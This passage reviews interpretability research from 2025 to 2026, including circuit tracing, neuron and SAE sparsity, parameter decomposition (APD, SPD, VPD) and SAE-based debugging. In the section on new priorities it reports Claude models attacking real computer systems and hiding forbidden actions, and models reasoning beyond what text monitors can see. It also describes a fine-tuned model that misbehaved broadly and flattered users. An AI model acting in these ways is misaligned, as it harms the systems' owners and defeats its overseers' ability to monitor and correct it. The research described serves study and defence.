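Anthropic had more success with such features in 2025. Its circuit tracing method comes closest to decompiling a network. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take the activations in one layer as input and help predict the MLP outputs in that layer and all later ones. MLPs, unlike attention, process each position in a text separately. For a given prompt, the researchers graph the features that led to the answer. They published an account of how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the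 model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, so it had computed the intermediate step internally.

These graphs do not explain whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which appears in them only as error terms. They also take the attention pattern as given, so they do not show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers a single prompt, whereas Sharkey wanted a network that researchers could inspect once and then use for every input.

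*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a further obstacle to reading a whole network in this way. Features in different layers interact through the model's ordinary activations, which have far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections between features would overlap even if the set of features were perfect. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that looks meaningful but does nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many weights that went unused across millions of tokens. Sharkey had expected to read causes from a decompiled network's weights without doing experiments. His transcoders might have avoided some of this problem by passing feature strengths directly from layer to layer, but with Anthropic's version, researchers still need data to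 tell which weights matter.

### Ordinary neurons

Sharkey had ruled out neurons early on because polysemantic neurons need long descriptions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reopened the question by comparing neurons with SAE features on grammar. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like" and not "likes". Let $m$ be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every other part to its average activation and calculated

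$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the parts ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest, in which case the same ratio should fall to 0.

Earlier comparisons had mostly used the outputs of MLPs. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside them. Each of these neurons passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to have a distinct role. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced the usual method of estimating each neuron's contribution with a more accurate one that takes one backward pass through the network instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, and neurons were as sparse as SAE features.

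They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example in Llama. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer in five of six cases. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

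Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and picking 23 neurons by hand could favor those that fit the hoped-for result. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But SAEs, unlike neurons, cost extra money to train and add reconstruction errors. If SAEs offer no advantage in sparsity, the case for them depends on whether their features are easier to describe in words than neurons are.

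In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company Sharkey had joined, challenged that advantage too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in one kind of model, and most neurons had a single role. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on models with secret designs.

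A companion essay, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% are in later designs of the same size trained on the same data. Cammarata attributes the difference to flaws in the old architecture, made worse by weak tools. Greenblatt had also questioned whether superposition was a good way to understand networks, though he thought it at least partly true. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and if it is right, the roadmap started from a wrong explanation of polysemantic neurons. The argument conflicts with years of work on SAEs, including the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that SAE features were easier to describe than neurons.

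### Practical use and new priorities

SAEs have been more useful for narrower jobs. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used one to find out why a model misbehaved. They had a model that developers had trained to give inaccurate health information, after which it behaved badly in unrelated areas too. They collected 35 pairs of responses, each pair containing one good and one bad response to the same prompt. Removing every feature in turn to see which ones mattered would have been too expensive, since their SAEs typically have two million. Instead they estimated the effect of removing feature $i$ as

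$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ the activations on the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the response with respect to the activations. The estimate is high when a feature is unusually active and makes the response more likely. They subtracted the good response's estimate from the bad response's, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the top 100 features.

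They then tested these features by strengthening or weakening them and having GPT-5 grade the new responses. Adjusting many of them changed how often the model misbehaved. They repeated the exercise with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, and the same feature, associated with outrage and extreme language, ranked first. Strengthening it in well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

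This shows that the feature can produce both kinds of behaviour, but not how training came to connect them. It also supports Sharkey's reply to Greenblatt that the accuracy needed depends on the use. Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed a good list of candidates to test by experiment, and an SAE can supply one even if its reconstruction is poor. Work on such tools continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include a variant that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

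In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. The next month, the Alignment Research Center released a set of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone still pursuing full understanding. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network the center's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Their standard for understanding is demanding, but these networks are also far smaller than GPT-2 small, which has more than 100 million parameters.

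Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued a goal close to Sharkey's, which was to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed direction partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partly to meet urgent needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what was happening inside the models when they did so. The team has found translating a model's internal activity into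 text more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

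## The move from activations to parameters, 2025 to 2026

Sharkey's team had turned from activations to parameters before most of this evidence about SAEs appeared. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the team published three methods for breaking up a network's parameters. The latest can break up most of a language model, but only a small one, and the model loses much of its performance when it runs on only the parts the method marks as important.

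### The case for parameters

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argued that an SAE trained on one layer is likely to find features of the activations rather than the features the model computes with. Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry over patterns in the data even when the network doesn't use those patterns. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone studying the activations would find the curve and might think the network had learned it.

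An SAE's features may also differ from the units the network uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty favours one feature for each combination over separate features for colour and shape, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of properties A and B.

In another example, ten neurons approximate $x^2$. The weights that follow use only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the rest of the space is a by-product of the calculation. That direction can be identified from the weights but not from the activations.

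These examples are hypothetical, and one of the post's authors agreed in a comment that they are not conclusive. They are also weaker evidence against end-to-end SAEs and transcoders, which use information from more than one layer and were already part of Sharkey's plan. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted that the standard versions of those tools could handle every example. They suggested using the weights, which specify everything the network does.

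One commenter objected that it is impossible to tell from the weights alone whether a network is safe, because the same weights might be safe on one kind of data and dangerous on another. The team's methods partly avoid this problem because they use data to search for the parameters that a network needs on each input.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The team's first method was attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested on toy networks. If we write all of a network's weights as one long list, $\theta^*$, APD learns several lists of the same length, called parameter components, $P_1, \dots, P_C$. It trains them with three losses:

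- Faithfulness: the components should add up to the original weights. The loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- Minimality: a few components should be enough for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and runs the network with only those weights. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
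- Simplicity: each component should do as little as possible. The loss penalises the rank of its matrices, which is roughly the number of separate directions they read from and write to.

These losses make the same trade-off between accuracy and length that Sharkey described in 2024, but apply it to the network's parameters instead of its activations.

The simplest test used the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that compresses five features into two numbers and recovers them:

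$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

$W$ has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature. It splits naturally into five matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere:

$$[w_1\; w_2\; w_3\; w_4\; w_5] = [w_1\; 0\; 0\; 0\; 0] + [0\; w_2\; 0\; 0\; 0] + \dots + [0\; 0\; 0\; 0\; w_5].$$

When only feature 3 is active, the input multiplies every column except $w_3$ by zero, so the network could use the third matrix alone and give almost the same output. The only difference comes from the small overlap between $w_3$ and the other columns, which the threshold should remove. The split is also simple, because each of the five matrices has rank one. Singular value decomposition cannot find this split, because it returns at most as many parts as the rank of $W$, which is two.

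APD found the five parts. Their directions matched the columns of $W$ with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, but their lengths averaged only 89% of the original. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94%. Braun and colleagues compared this shrinkage to the way SAEs underestimate feature strengths. Training on the five-feature network was also brittle and needed a special adjustment.

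A harder test used a network that approximates $y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so most neurons have to help compute several of these functions. APD learned a component for each function, using much the same neurons as the original network. Braun and colleagues then ablated half the components at a time. The output barely changed if they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they did not. Some components partly handled a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were split between two layers. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than a solution in superposition should, so the test may not show that APD can separate computations in superposition.

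APD could not scale to real models for several reasons. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components need a thousand times the memory. Researchers have to choose $k$ in advance, but they would not normally know how many components a real model uses at once. Gradients can also poorly predict the effect of removing a component. Even on toy networks, APD found the right answer only within a narrow range of settings.

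### Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced most of this machinery. All three researchers had by then moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on the method at Apollo.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Two vectors describe each subcomponent, one for the direction it reads from and one for the direction it writes to. For a 768 × 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent therefore takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Researchers then need to group the subcomponents that work together across a network.

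SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed $k$ with a learned causal importance, $g$, between 0 and 1. This predicts how far a subcomponent is needed on a given input. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g = 1$, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g = 0.2$, its multiplier can be anything from 0.2 to 1. One loss requires the network to give its original output despite these partial ablations, and another penalises high values of $g$. The cheapest solution is to give high importance only to subcomponents that the network cannot do without.

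SPD worked on all of APD's toy networks and on two harder ones that APD could not handle, and it avoided the shrinkage. Other researchers have since applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small and to a transformer trained on an artificial task, where they found induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. These results are encouraging, but Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that nobody applying SPD had checked whether the results survived the worst possible ablations. When the team tried SPD on language models, the results often did not survive them.

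### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Random ablations mostly test average cases. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues abbreviate to VPD, adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging values of $r$. It can change only what the method has marked as unimportant, so if the importances are right, it should not be able to do much harm. VPD has five losses:

- Adversarial reconstruction: the output should survive the worst ablations that the optimiser finds.
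- Stochastic reconstruction: the output should survive random ablations, as in SPD.
- Importance minimality: few subcomponents should be important on any one input.
- Frequency minimality: no subcomponent should do several unrelated jobs.
- Leftover size: anything in the original weights that the subcomponents miss should be small.

The frequency loss is needed because a rank-one matrix can still contain two unrelated circuits. Suppose one subcomponent is important at 500 of 1,000 positions in a text and could be split into two that are important at 250 each. The importance loss is 0.5 in both cases, so it does not encourage the split. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's share of positions by $\log_2(1 + \text{its count})$, which gives 4.48 for the single subcomponent and a total of 3.99 for the pair, so minimising it favours the split.

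Adversarial ablation also rules out lookup tables, the problem that Jenner had raised about SAEs. For example, a network might have a single weight of 3, which multiplies its input. A false decomposition could split this weight into a 3 for the input 1, another 3 for the input 2, and a leftover of −3 so that the parts sum to 3. Keeping only the part assigned to each input gives perfect outputs. But on the input 1, the method marks the other two parts as unimportant, so an adversary may keep the second part and remove the leftover. The weight becomes 6 and the output is wrong. To pass this test, components must not interfere with one another's computations, which should let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network.

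A search without an adversary can also give a very misleading account of a real model. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They looked for a small set of subcomponents that could make this prediction and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary controlled the other subcomponents. A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six are enough to produce "her", but they leave out much of the computation that makes it more likely than other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same flaw.

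### A language model in about 10,000 parts

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in those layers. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, are important at each position in a text.

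The number of subcomponents VPD uses seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When they varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, on a slightly different count. Transcoders used almost every feature they were given. VPD's stability is an advantage over SAEs, whose features change with the size of the dictionary.

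VPD finds different subcomponents when training is repeated, so they may not be the model's fundamental units. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it from different random starts and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was about 0.5 for both the read and write directions, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

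The clearest progress was on attention, which Sharkey had considered essential to his plan and which SAEs had never handled well. VPD's subcomponents usually span several attention heads. In the second layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating that query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention, while ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

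Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. These mistaken links are useful to know about because they show what the model does, which differs from what a linguist would expect. Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few such behaviours, mostly in one layer, and did not trace how later layers use the results.

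Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is important mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix, a standard technique called LoRA. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. They admit that they cherry-picked the task, so the edit shows only that someone can use a subcomponent's apparent role to change the model predictably.

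### How much of the model survives

For each ablation, the table shows the model's prediction loss and the share of the original model's training compute needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents used | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
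| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. The figures from 8% to 27% are the relevant ones, because they measure how well the model performs without the parts that VPD marks as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues compare them with an SAE that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD did about as well across all the layers of its model, but the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size. None of these figures settles Greenblatt's bet about recovering 75%, because the bet concerned explanations that people can read.

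Stronger adversaries do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the originals using KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 steps to improve its attack, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so the last result is much worse than guessing.

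Some weakness is acceptable because an adversary could change the output even if the decomposition were correct. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel out, but an adversary could remove the negative noise and keep the positive. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same choices across a batch of texts when they tested the model. They think much greater robustness is possible but do not know how much is enough. Until someone finds out, nobody can be sure that explanations of single inputs will combine as intended.

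### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with transcoders and compared them with VPD. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD raised the prediction loss less at the same sparsity, whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters. But transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's activations, while VPD is trained on the model's final output, which is closer to what the test measures.

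They therefore trained transcoders on the final output too, some with clean inputs (the original model's activations) and others with inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much prediction loss rose when the researchers tested ordinary per-layer transcoders on both kinds of input.

| Method | Tested on the inputs it was trained for | Tested on the other kind |
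|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's figures are the same in both columns because its training does not favour either kind of input. With matched training, VPD loses its clear lead, and the best transcoders beat it on their own test. But those transcoders fail badly on the other test, which suggests they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of copying what each layer does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, with a rise of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place. For understanding how the original model works, VPD's consistency matters more than the best score on a single test.

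### Objections that remain

One reader of the 2026 paper worried that the method depends on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the circuits that matter most for safety may be active much more often. If a model had learned to deceive people, for example, the circuits responsible might influence much of what it wrote.

One author replied that the pair of subcomponents for attending to recent tokens is important at almost every position, and VPD still found it. This one example doesn't answer the objection, because the difficulty is in telling several such circuits apart. The author conceded that VPD would have trouble if one layer contained many circuits that were always active. In theory, it should be able to separate two circuits that are often but not always active together, but the author did not know whether it could do so in practice.

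Another problem is that VPD optimizes for a short description of the parameters used on each input, but researchers want a short description of the computation, including what happens when signals from different subcomponents combine at a neuron's threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the parameter description is "merely a proxy" for the length of the computation's description, and that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

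Similarly, VPD's circuit diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. Sharkey's 2024 plan called for a decompiled network that would run on interpretable parts. VPD's subcomponents can run as a network because they add up to nearly the original weights, but researchers still have to work out what they compute together.
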